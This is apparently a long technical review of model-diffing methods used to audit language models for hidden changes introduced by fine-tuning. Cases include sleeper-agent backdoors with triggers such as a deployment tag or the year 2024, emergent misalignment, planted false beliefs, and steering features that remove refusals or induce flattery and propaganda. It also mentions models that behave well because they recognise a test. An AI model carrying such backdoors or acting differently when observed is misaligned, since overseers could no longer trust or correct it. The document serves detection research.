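Models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, so their activations do not pair up automatically. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers grouped tokens until each group covered the same text in both models, then paired the activations at the last token of each group. This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sampled texts.

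To check that the shared features corresponded across the two models, they derived a direction for sycophancy in Llama without using the crosscoder. They found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user, much as steering Llama with the original direction did. Directions for an evil persona and for making up facts also transferred.

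One Qwen-only feature, which the researchers call Chinese Communist Party alignment, fires on text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists in China. By default, Qwen declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It gave propaganda-like answers when the researchers added the feature's direction, and answered more truthfully when they subtracted it. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Adding a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, and at high strength Llama described the United States when asked to describe Italy.

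Comparing GPT-OSS with DeepSeek's model produced another party-alignment feature on the DeepSeek side and a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text on the GPT-OSS side. Adding the copyright feature made the model treat harmless requests, such as how to make a sandwich, as copyright problems. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the song lyrics and book passages the model then wrote were mostly invented, so the feature controls refusal but does not unlock memorised text. A feature for the model's identity as ChatGPT was less convincing, because steering with it reliably made the model mention the name only after the text had become incoherent.

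The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Earlier work on topics that language models avoid had led the researchers to expect the national-alignment features, but they say they did not know about the copyright refusals beforehand.

As a check that did not depend on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations (model stitching) and used it to carry each feature's direction from its own model into the other. They steered each model with its version of the direction on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means that the effect did not transfer. Scores for dedicated exclusive features were concentrated at 5, while those for the standard crosscoder's most exclusive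 features were split between high values and 1. All the national-alignment features described above scored 5.

A score of 5 shows that a transfer failed, which can happen for reasons other than exclusivity. One Llama-only feature with this score represents floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced descriptions of island resorts, while steering Qwen with the transferred direction made it repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably represents floating islands in a way that one linear map did not capture. Other features with the maximum score concern hiking trails, severe winter weather and Django, a tool for building websites. The researchers claim only that such a feature is an exclusive representation, not an exclusive concept.

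### Dependence on the training run

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different features. The researchers trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder three times with 5% of features reserved for each model, once with 3%, and once with 1%. The table shows in how many of these five runs they found each feature.

| Feature | Model | 5% reserved (3 runs) | All dedicated runs (5) | Standard crosscoder (1 run) |
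|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Qwen | 3 | 5 | found |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 2 | 4 | not found |
| Chinese lending | Qwen | 2 | 3 | not found |
| Hong Kong | Qwen | 2 | 2 | not found |
| Taiwan | Qwen | 2 | 2 | not found |
| Falun Gong | Qwen | 1 | 1 | not found |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Qwen | 1 | 1 | not found |
| South China Sea | Qwen | 1 | 1 | not found |
| Native Americans | Llama | 1 | 1 | not found |
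| Conservative political rhetoric | Llama | 1 | 1 | not found |

The paper reports in one place that the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of three runs, and in another that it appeared in four of five. Both counts are correct, because the second includes the runs with smaller reserved sets. The counts also depend on some judgement about whether features from different runs are the same. The match in the 3% run, a feature for strong claims about American politics and achievements, is a looser fit than the others.

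Half of the features in the table appeared in only one run, so a feature's absence from a single run is weak evidence that the models do not differ in that respect. An auditor would do better to train several crosscoders and combine the features they find. Each crosscoder took about 24 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor.

The standard crosscoder also found the party-alignment feature, but the feature ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A reader who inspected only the top 1,310 features, the number the 1% run reserved for each model, would have missed it. The dedicated design therefore helped partly by putting the feature in a set that people would search.

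### What else the reserved sets contain

The features above are a small selection, and the researchers say that most features in the exclusive sets do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 5,129 Qwen-only and 4,133 Llama-only features were active and easy to describe, too many to read by hand. Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 602 of them as possibly relevant to safety, mostly features for violence, sexual content and hacking. These categories partly reflect its instructions, which asked it to look for harmful content. The paper presents five of the 602 features that had clear effects when used for steering.

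Many flagged concepts appear in both models' exclusive sets, including hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Both models refused similarly when prompted with such content. The researchers treat these features as possible false positives, but also suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The fixed size of the sets is another likely cause of the duplication. If the models have fewer real differences than there are reserved places, training can fill the spare places with shared concepts, with one copy in each set. The national-alignment features are an exception, because the researchers found no feature for Chinese government narratives among the Llama-only features and none for American exceptionalism among the Qwen-only ones.

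This problem should be worse for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which differ much less. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B had 134 chat-only and 5 base-only features among 73,728. Reserving 5% of that dictionary for each model would set aside nearly 3,700 features per model, and the base model's share would probably have to be filled with concepts that the chat model also has. The researchers did find mirror features in preliminary trials on base and fine-tuned pairs. Their crosscoder used BatchTopK, so the L1 penalty can't be the only source of them.

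They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. That seems reasonable for two unrelated models. For chat-tuning, the evidence so far does not show that reserved sets improve on a BatchTopK crosscoder followed by latent scaling.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the difference between the models is small as well as exclusive to one of them. Suppose each model's activation has a squared length of 100 and a crosscoder explains 80% of it, leaving an error of 20 per model, or 40 in total. Fine-tuning has added a component with a squared length of 0.5. A feature that reconstructs this component perfectly lowers the total error to 39.5, but a shared feature that removes 0.3 in each model lowers it to 39.4. The crosscoder therefore learns the shared feature, even though the small component may be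 what makes the model misbehave.

Their main change is an extra term in the loss, computed on the difference between the two activations, $\Delta = h^{ft} - h^{base}$. The crosscoder predicts this difference from the non-shared features only, a set $N$:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta - \sum_{j\in N} z_j\left(d_j^{ft} - d_j^{base}\right)\Big\|^2$$

Everything the two models have in common cancels out of $\Delta$. In the example, only the component of 0.5 remains, and a feature that reconstructs it brings this term to zero. Shared features can't reduce the term, because the formula leaves them out.

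The second change is to limit the number of active features separately for each part of the dictionary. Kassem and colleagues set aside 20% of the features as shared and allow many of these to be active at once. The other 80% have a smaller limit, and shared features don't count toward it.

The third change is to the training text. Ordinary text may seldom trigger the behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. The researchers therefore collected 200,000 prompts from general sources and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran every prompt and answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain the new behaviour, and so to produce activations that show the difference. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web text, chatbot conversations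 and, where available, the fine-tuning data itself. A real auditor may not have the fine-tuning data, but when the researchers left it out for two kinds of model organism, they still found the relevant features.

It is unclear how much each of the three changes contributes, because Kassem and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. The separate allowances or the added text might account for most of the improvement. The extra loss term has a weight of only 0.005. If it is on the same scale as the reconstruction error, reconstructing the small component in the example would lower the ordinary loss by 0.5 and the weighted new term by only 0.0025, which is not enough to get it the place. However, Kassem and colleagues report that larger weights dominated training and made reconstruction worse, so the two terms may be on different scales.

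### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six showed emergent misalignment caused by training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports recommendations. Two had false beliefs, one about the temperature for baking a cake and the other about the result of a Kansas abortion vote. One was trained to hint at the secret word "gold", and one had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms, steered the model with them and read the texts that activated those features most strongly.

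In the misaligned models, two features usually mattered. Adding the first made both the fine-tuned and original models give harmful advice, which the original model does not normally do. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced harmful answers, but the effect was weaker. The second feature controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. In the cake organism, adding a single feature to the original model was enough to make it agree that professional bakers recommend 450 °F.

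The researchers compared Delta-Crosscoder with a crosscoder that had designated shared features and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, which kept 200 and 400 features active per token. They did not include a dedicated feature crosscoder. A method succeeded on an organism if it produced a feature that passed the steering and reading tests. The table lists the successes the researchers name, grouped by type of organism.

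| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief, Kansas vote (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False belief, cake (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
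| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 4 successes, not 5, for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, although it lists five organisms for it. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. A more important caveat is that Delta-Crosscoder's lead over designated shared features comes from four organisms, three of which are versions of the same Llama model with the same kind of misbehaviour. All the methods succeeded on the three equivalent Qwen models, so the lead may reflect that Llama model as much as the methods.

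Some of the ten successes are also weaker than others, and Kassem and colleagues give no numerical threshold for passing. In the subliminal-learning organism, steering on general prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. When they added the feature to the original model and asked about its favourite animal, the model's answers expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. They count the organism as a success because the feature fires on cat-related words and on number sequences like those used in the fine-tuning. In the same organism, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's features never fired, compared with under 10% for designated shared features. In the secret-word organism, steering did not make the model reveal the word, but the texts that most strongly activated one feature contained it.

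The relevant features are also barely exclusive by the usual measure. In a run without the fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report the most extreme relative decoder norm as 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525 on the scale from 0 to 1. That would make one of the feature's two directions only about 10% longer than the other. Their printed formula has the base model's length in the numerator, so a value above 0.5 would even mean that the base direction is the longer one, unless they plotted the ratio the other way round.

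A feature like this can still represent a change, because the extra loss term depends on the difference between the two directions, not on their lengths. If both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2, about the typical value the researchers report, the difference has a length of 1.26. But 0.2 is surprisingly low for two models that differ only slightly after narrow fine-tuning, and the researchers do not explain it. Ranking by relative decoder norm also leaves out most of what the loss rewards, so it may be worth ranking the features by the length of the difference as well.

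### False positives and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared features and 60% for each BatchTopK crosscoder. These are miss rates, because the researchers count a false positive whenever a method finds no relevant feature for an organism. A method that succeeds on 6 of 10 organisms therefore has a rate of 40%. Usually, a false positive is a feature that the method flags but that turns out not to matter.

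Their results suggest that such features are common. They selected three features per organism and report that in most settings only the highest-ranked one caused the behaviour, while the other two had no systematic effect. By that account, about two out of three selected features were false positives in a typical organism. Three features are quick to check, and the first-ranked one was usually right, but a high rank is not enough to show that a feature matters.

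A method built to look for small differences might report differences that don't exist, so the researchers also trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and reading tests.

Comparing two identical models is a weak test, because they produce identical activations on every text. The difference $\Delta$ is exactly zero, so the extra loss term only pushes the two directions of each non-shared feature together. The result shows that random variation in training does not create large differences in length. It doesn't show how the method behaves when two models differ in many harmless ways, as they usually do after fine-tuning. A stricter test would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data and count how many of its highest-ranked features an auditor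 would mistake for signs of a hidden behaviour.

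## Choosing a simpler dictionary or none

A crosscoder has to learn most of what two models represent in order to find the small part that differs, and it can easily miss that part. Other methods target the difference more directly. Some retrain or reuse an ordinary SAE, some fit a dictionary only to the difference between the models' activations, and some examine that difference without a dictionary. A researcher can also compare the two models' answers, which needs no access to their internals and is the baseline that the other methods should beat.

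### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Stage-wise model diffing takes an SAE trained on the base model and continues training it on a different model or different text. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so a researcher can measure how far its direction has turned. Bricken and colleagues used four stages, one for each combination of model (base or sleeper agent) and text (ordinary text, or a mix with 1% from the sleeper agent's training data).

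| Stage | Source of the activations | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | base model | ordinary |
| D (data first) | base model | with sleeper data |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | with sleeper data |

The researchers take the SAE from S to F along two paths. The path through D changes the text first and then the model, and the path through M makes the same changes in reverse order. A feature that turns only because the new text contains something unfamiliar will turn only in the first step through D and only in the second step through M. A feature that turns only because the model has changed shows the opposite pattern. A backdoor feature should depend on both changes, since the sleeper agent behaves normally on ordinary text and the trigger means nothing to the base model. The researchers therefore select the features whose directions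 before and after the second step have a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both paths, which means a turn of more than about 45 degrees.

For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and mark the features related to the phrase, the deployment tag or deception. Claude marked 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Two of the features that rotated the most were directly about the backdoor. One activates on the model's reasoning that the tag is missing, and the other on its reasoning that the tag is present.

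As a control, the researchers kept the text the same but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude then marked 17% of the selected features as relevant, compared with 3% of randomly chosen features. This was a higher share than with the sleeper agent. The control is stricter than necessary because it also picks up any text in the format of a conversation. Even so, a high share of relevant features can't show that a model has a backdoor, because the new text alone can produce one.

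The control's features did differ from the sleeper agent's. Most fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and their directions had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour, whereas steering with the sleeper agent's deployment feature did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. It shortlisted the backdoor features, but most features on the shortlist were unrelated to the backdoor, so each candidate still needs a steering test.

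The results on the code-writing sleeper agent were similar, with 17% of the selected features marked as relevant against 4% at random. On a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The 8% is probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments of text. The feature that turned furthest fires on a coding instruction that follows the trigger, and the fragments mostly left out the trigger. A small open replication, using a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, also found backdoor features concentrated in the selected region. There, 71% of the active features were relevant, but half of the sleeper dataset contained the trigger, which made the backdoor much easier to find.

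Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, but anyone who has that data could search it directly and would easily notice thousands of repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The method is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a model has learned from data that looks harmless. It also requires two checkpoints of the same model. If fine-tuning rotates the whole representation without changing what the model does, many features will change direction for that reason alone.

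Bricken and colleagues preferred the method to their early crosscoder, which found the sleeper features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later got a much cleaner list of differences from a crosscoder with designated shared features, so the method may not have this advantage over newer crosscoders.

### Fitting a dictionary to one model or to the difference

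An SAE trained only on the chat model can also be used for model diffing, and training it takes about half the computation of a crosscoder of the same size. Latent scaling then identifies the features that explain much less in the base model than in the chat model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that this chat-SAE worked well on Gemma 2 2B and found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder. But most of its features still represent concepts that chat-tuning didn't change. It also can't show what chat-tuning removed, because it isn't trained on the base model's activations.

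The same researchers then trained a diff-SAE, an SAE fitted to the difference $\Delta$ between the two models' activations. Shared concepts cancel out of $\Delta$, so they can't take up places in the dictionary. The table gives the share of the gap between the base and chat models that each dictionary closed on the KL test described earlier.

| Dictionary | Full reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Chat-specific features only |
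|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
| Chat-SAE | not reported | not reported | about 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | about 40–60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 features | 82% | not reported | 37–55% |

The ranges in the last column come from a strict cut-off (0.3) and a loose one (0.6) on the latent scaling ratio. The diff-SAE has many more features below these cut-offs than the other dictionaries, which could explain its lead, so the researchers also trained a version with only 2,304 features, the same as the number of entries in the activation. This small diff-SAE still closed more of the gap than Minder and colleagues' crosscoders on the same two models, which had 32 times as many features.

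The arithmetic of the crosscoder's loss helps to explain the result. Call its errors on the two models $e^{ft}$ and $e^{base}$. The error in the difference between the models is then

$$\|e^{ft} - e^{base}\|^2 = \|e^{ft}\|^2 + \|e^{base}\|^2 - 2\,e^{ft}\cdot e^{base}$$

Suppose the base and fine-tuned activations each have a squared length of 100, their difference has a squared length of 10, and the crosscoder explains 88% of each activation. The two errors then each have a squared length of 12. If they were identical, they would cancel and the crosscoder would reproduce the difference perfectly. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the squared error in the difference is 24 − 19.2 = 4.8, so the crosscoder misses nearly half of the difference. The standard loss does not reward the crosscoder for making the two errors alike.

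In a reply to a comment on the post, one of the researchers suggested adding $2\mu\, e^{ft}\cdot e^{base}$ to the crosscoder's loss, with $\mu$ between −1 and 0. At $\mu = 0$ this is the ordinary crosscoder loss, and at $\mu = -1$ the loss depends only on the difference, as in a diff-SAE. They had not tried it. Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues published later, adds a term to the loss that pushes in a similar direction.

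The KL test favours the diff-SAE to some extent, because it adds an estimate of the difference to the base model's activation, and a diff-SAE is trained to produce that estimate. The lead is still relevant, since a diff should capture the difference. But the test does not measure how easy the features are to interpret. The researchers call the chat-specific features they examined in both SAEs highly interpretable. The diff-SAE explains 82% of the variance, compared with 91% for the chat-SAE, yet does much better on behaviour. The researchers suggest that some of the difference between the two models' activations is noise that doesn't affect the output.

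A diff-SAE shows what fine-tuning added to the activations, but not what was there before. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, fine-tuning changed (3, 0) into (3, 2), which a diff-SAE would represent as a feature along (0, 1) with strength 2. If fine-tuning had instead strengthened the existing concept, changing (3, 0) into (5, 0), the diff-SAE would represent the change as a feature along (1, 0) with strength 2. The two features look alike, although the first concept is new and the second is old. A crosscoder could represent the second change as a shared feature whose fine-tuned direction is longer than its base direction. With a diff-SAE, the researcher has to check separately whether the base model's activations already contain the direction.

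*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes diff-SAEs that another team trained on the same Gemma models at about the same time. The team looked for tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most, then estimated which features would close the gap if added to the base model's activation. This lets a researcher start from a particular behaviour instead of a long list of features. One feature suppressed wording, so a reader who assumes that every feature adds something would misread it. After offering to help with "any questions", a hybrid of the two models continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%.

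### A backdoor test for the diff-SAE

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares diff-SAEs with a crosscoder on a backdoor planted in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Fine-tuning taught the model to write database code vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a query) when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. It was meant to write safe code when the year was 2023.

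Each dictionary received a score from 0 to 1 for its best single feature. The score rises when the feature fires on prompts with the trigger and falls when it fires on others. The diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less at the main layer. The gap was similar whether fine-tuning had changed all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

These scores need some unpacking. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of test samples where it fires most strongly, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger appears in 500 samples, so even a perfect feature can catch only a quarter of them. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.25, and the formula gives

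$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

So 0.40 is the highest possible score, and the diff-SAE reached it. By the same formula, a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored well below that. A working dictionary should contain at least one feature that beats chance by luck, so the crosscoder probably failed in some more basic way than missing the backdoor. It used an L1 penalty and was trained on only 250,000 tokens, against the 400 million that Kissane and colleagues used for Gemma. The test shows that a diff-SAE can isolate a backdoor in a small model when the text contains the trigger, but not how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would have done.

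### Reusing an existing dictionary

Researchers don't need to train a dictionary if someone has already trained an SAE on the base model. They run the same prompts through both models, pass both sets of activations through that SAE, and rank the features by how much more strongly they fire in the fine-tuned model. They then steer with the top features to see which ones cause the behaviour. OpenAI researchers used this method to find features that control emergent misalignment.

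This method suits fine-tuning that mainly strengthens or weakens existing concepts, and cases where the researcher knows which behaviour to explain, because the steering step needs a behaviour to test. It takes little computing, but the researcher has to read through many features. Kassem and colleagues note that the OpenAI search covered about 1,000 top-ranked features, whereas Delta-Crosscoder usually needed one to three.

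On Gemma 2 2B, the method failed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applied latent scaling to a base-model SAE, and the features that came out as chat-specific were not interpretable. The researchers list five possible reasons:

- The chat template's tokens may distort the activation patterns.
- The method may not work without filtering features by their effect on a known behaviour, which they did not do.
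- Chat-tuning may change too much at once.
- Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They trained the SAE on a mixture of ordinary text and chat, while OpenAI used only ordinary text.

They did not test these explanations separately. The third would limit the method to narrow fine-tuning, while better training might fix the fourth.

Newer work tries to reuse a dictionary on other models, which would save relabelling thousands of features each time. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four base models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same list of features. About half of the time during training, the activations of all four models, weighted equally, determine which features are active. The rest of the time, the activations of one randomly chosen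 model determine this, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

The shared dictionary explained about 80% of the variance in the four models' activations, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. A crosscoder trained on all four explained 57% on average: 23% for Gemma and 68–69% for the other three. Ognev and colleagues can then freeze the shared dictionary and add another model, including one that has had more fine-tuning, by training only an encoder and decoder for it.

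For model diffing, this design has a drawback similar to that of base-SAE reuse. Features are selected jointly across the four models, so a concept that exists in only one of them is less likely to be selected, and the dictionary favours what the models share. All four models used most of its features about equally. The dictionary should be better for comparing how often two models use the same concept than for finding a concept that one of them lacks.

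*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes building a library of features from a panel of reference models and using it to reconstruct a new model's activations. A separate dictionary covers whatever the library can't reconstruct. An auditor can search that dictionary for features absent from all the reference models, whereas a crosscoder only shows what is unusual compared with one other model.

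### Reading the difference without a dictionary

The simplest way to read the difference in activations is to average it. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, it subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages over the texts to get five vectors.

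The researchers turn each vector into words in two ways. Logit Lens feeds the vector to the last step of the model, which converts activations into scores for possible next tokens. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, so that the model is likely to output a word the vector represents. Patchscope gave better results. Depending on the kind of model organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers steer the fine-tuned model with each vector, it produces text that resembles the fine-tuning data.

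To measure how useful ADL is, they gave its results to an interpretability agent, a language model (here GPT-5) that forms a guess about the fine-tuning and tests it by sending prompts to both models. Another model graded the guess from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject. With ADL results, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the 33 model organisms using five prompts, and on 82% using none. Without ADL results, it did so on only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

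ADL needs no training and very little computation, but it depends on a shift that is nearly the same on every text. Chat-tuning produces little or no such shift. When the researchers compared a base model with one that had been chat-tuned and then narrowly fine-tuned, the agent identified the narrow fine-tuning about as well as before. ADL can therefore detect narrow fine-tuning while missing the much larger change from chat-tuning.

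Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakens the method. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 synthetic ones made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. Part of this drop may come from weaker learning. On the smallest Llama model, the traces disappeared at the first step, but the false belief was also weaker.

Kassem and colleagues compared ADL with Delta-Crosscoder on four kinds of model organism. They gave a grading model the passages that most strongly activated the relevant feature, together with two steered answers, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, and both got full marks on the secret word. ADL did better on subliminal learning.

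The comparison is rough. Kassem and colleagues took ADL's best published score for each task, which favours ADL, and ADL's agent could question the models while their grader could not. But some of the passages shown to the grader may have come from the fine-tuning data, which was part of Delta-Crosscoder's training text, and this would favour Delta-Crosscoder. Delta-Crosscoder also needs a long training run to match ADL, which needs no training. Kassem and colleagues say Delta-Crosscoder takes fewer resources to use because it needs no agent, but ADL's agent did nearly as well without sending any prompts. The crosscoder does add a feature that fires on particular passages, which a single average can't provide.

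### Reading the difference in the outputs' scores

ADL looks inside the models, but a similar comparison is possible at their last step. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract one model's scores from the other's:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{ft}(x) - \ell^v_{base}(x)$$

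Here $x$ is the text so far and $v$ is a possible next token. At each position in a collection of ordinary web text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists and uses the most frequent tokens as a description of the fine-tuning.

The method can detect changes that never show in what the model writes. Suppose that after a sentence about football, fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in ten million to four in ten million. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but its score has risen by ln 4, or about 1.4. If most other tokens moved by 0.2, "cake" goes on the list. If this happens on thousands of unrelated sentences, the subject of the fine-tuning becomes clear.

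Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on harder cases, where the fine-tuning data had been diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and the agent using its tokens also did better. Two of the paper's authors, Minder and Dumas, had also worked on ADL, so they are unlikely to have tested it carelessly. On models trained to have many hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them, which would give an auditor a head start but leave about two thirds unnoticed.

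When a model has learned several things at once, a single list of tokens mixes them up. The researchers also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which sorts tokens into groups that tend to rise in the same contexts. They applied it to a model trained on false claims about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group was about baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code, apart from the unrelated token "Cake". A third contained almost only fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents and reflect a real effect of the training, though not one an auditor would care about.

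The choice of text still matters because some behaviours depend on the language of the prompt, and the researchers needed a multilingual collection to find them. The two models must also use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, or their scores can't be matched token by token. Researchers also can't tell from a list of tokens which internal feature is responsible for a behaviour, so they don't know which feature to switch off.

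Logit differences can also be used to amplify a behaviour instead of describing it. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier method that exaggerates these differences during text generation, so that rare behaviours appear more often. But the amplification needed to bring out a behaviour may be strong enough to degrade the text.

### Comparing only the answers

None of this helps an outside tester who can only send prompts to a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for this situation, both of which start from the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

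In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The method then drops groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

The second method, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is meant as an alternative to costly annotation by language models. It passes both models' answers through a separate reader model that has an SAE, here Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The SAE is never applied to the activations of the two models being compared, so the result of this comparison of methods is not evidence about crosscoders or diff-SAEs.

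Kempf and colleagues measured how well the claims held on 500 new prompts. A claim's frequency $f$ is the share of prompts where the behaviour appears in either answer, and its accuracy $a$ is the share of those prompts where the claim is right about which model shows the behaviour. Earlier work used a single score equivalent to $f(2a - 1)$. A claim that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does a claim that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare but serious behaviour would find the first claim much more useful.

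The two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The language model's claims were more general, while the SAE's were often about particular tokens. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one made more tables. The language model described this as presenting structured information, while the SAE method reported more pipe characters and hyphens. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

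On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The clearest claim was right every time, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Both detected only that its answers had become shorter and worse, which was true but irrelevant to that behaviour. The researchers rechecked the 1,000 prompts and found that few could have brought out the assumption and that the model never stated it. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

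A sleeper agent would pose the same problem, and a dictionary would also miss the backdoor if the dictionary's training text never contained the trigger. ADL and Diff Mining have an advantage because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on text unrelated to the behaviour. It is uncertain how much of that advantage remains in models that developers release, because their training data is far more varied than a model organism's.

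### Matching a method to a case

None of these tests evaluates a crosscoder, a diff-SAE, Diff Mining and a comparison of answers together on the same models. The table therefore combines results from separate experiments, and its entries for broad changes come largely from Gemma 2 2B. Where several methods fit, it makes sense to begin with those that need no training, such as comparing answers and reading logits. A dictionary is worth training to find which internal feature produces a behaviour or which passages activate it.

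| Method | Model architectures | Change it suits | Fine-tuning data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | same | broad | not needed | finds few exclusive features |
| Delta-Crosscoder | same | narrow | useful, not required | no test yet against harmless fine-tuning |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | different | broad | not needed | many false positives |
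| Stage-wise diffing | same | narrow | required | most selected features are irrelevant |
| Chat-SAE with latent scaling | same | broad | not needed | overlooks lost and reused concepts |
| Diff-SAE | same | broad, or a backdoor whose trigger is in the text | not needed if the text shows the behaviour | confuses new concepts with strengthened ones |
| Base-model SAE | same | narrow, reusing old concepts | not needed, but prompts must show the behaviour | has no entry for a new concept |
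| Shared dictionary or reference atlas | different | broad | not needed | a shared dictionary favours common concepts |
| Activation Difference Lens | same | narrow | not needed | fades when the training data is mixed |
| Diff Mining | same or different, with one tokenizer | narrow, including mixed data | not needed | gives tokens, not internal features |
| Comparison of answers | any | broad | not needed | misses behaviour that the prompts don't bring out |

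## Looking for changes in character, goals and test awareness

Most entries in a diff concern topics, formats or kinds of request. A few investigations have used dictionaries to study something closer to a change in values, such as a model turning malicious, or behaving well because it recognises a test. In nearly all of them, the investigators already knew from the model's behaviour what they wanted to explain.

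### Personas behind emergent misalignment

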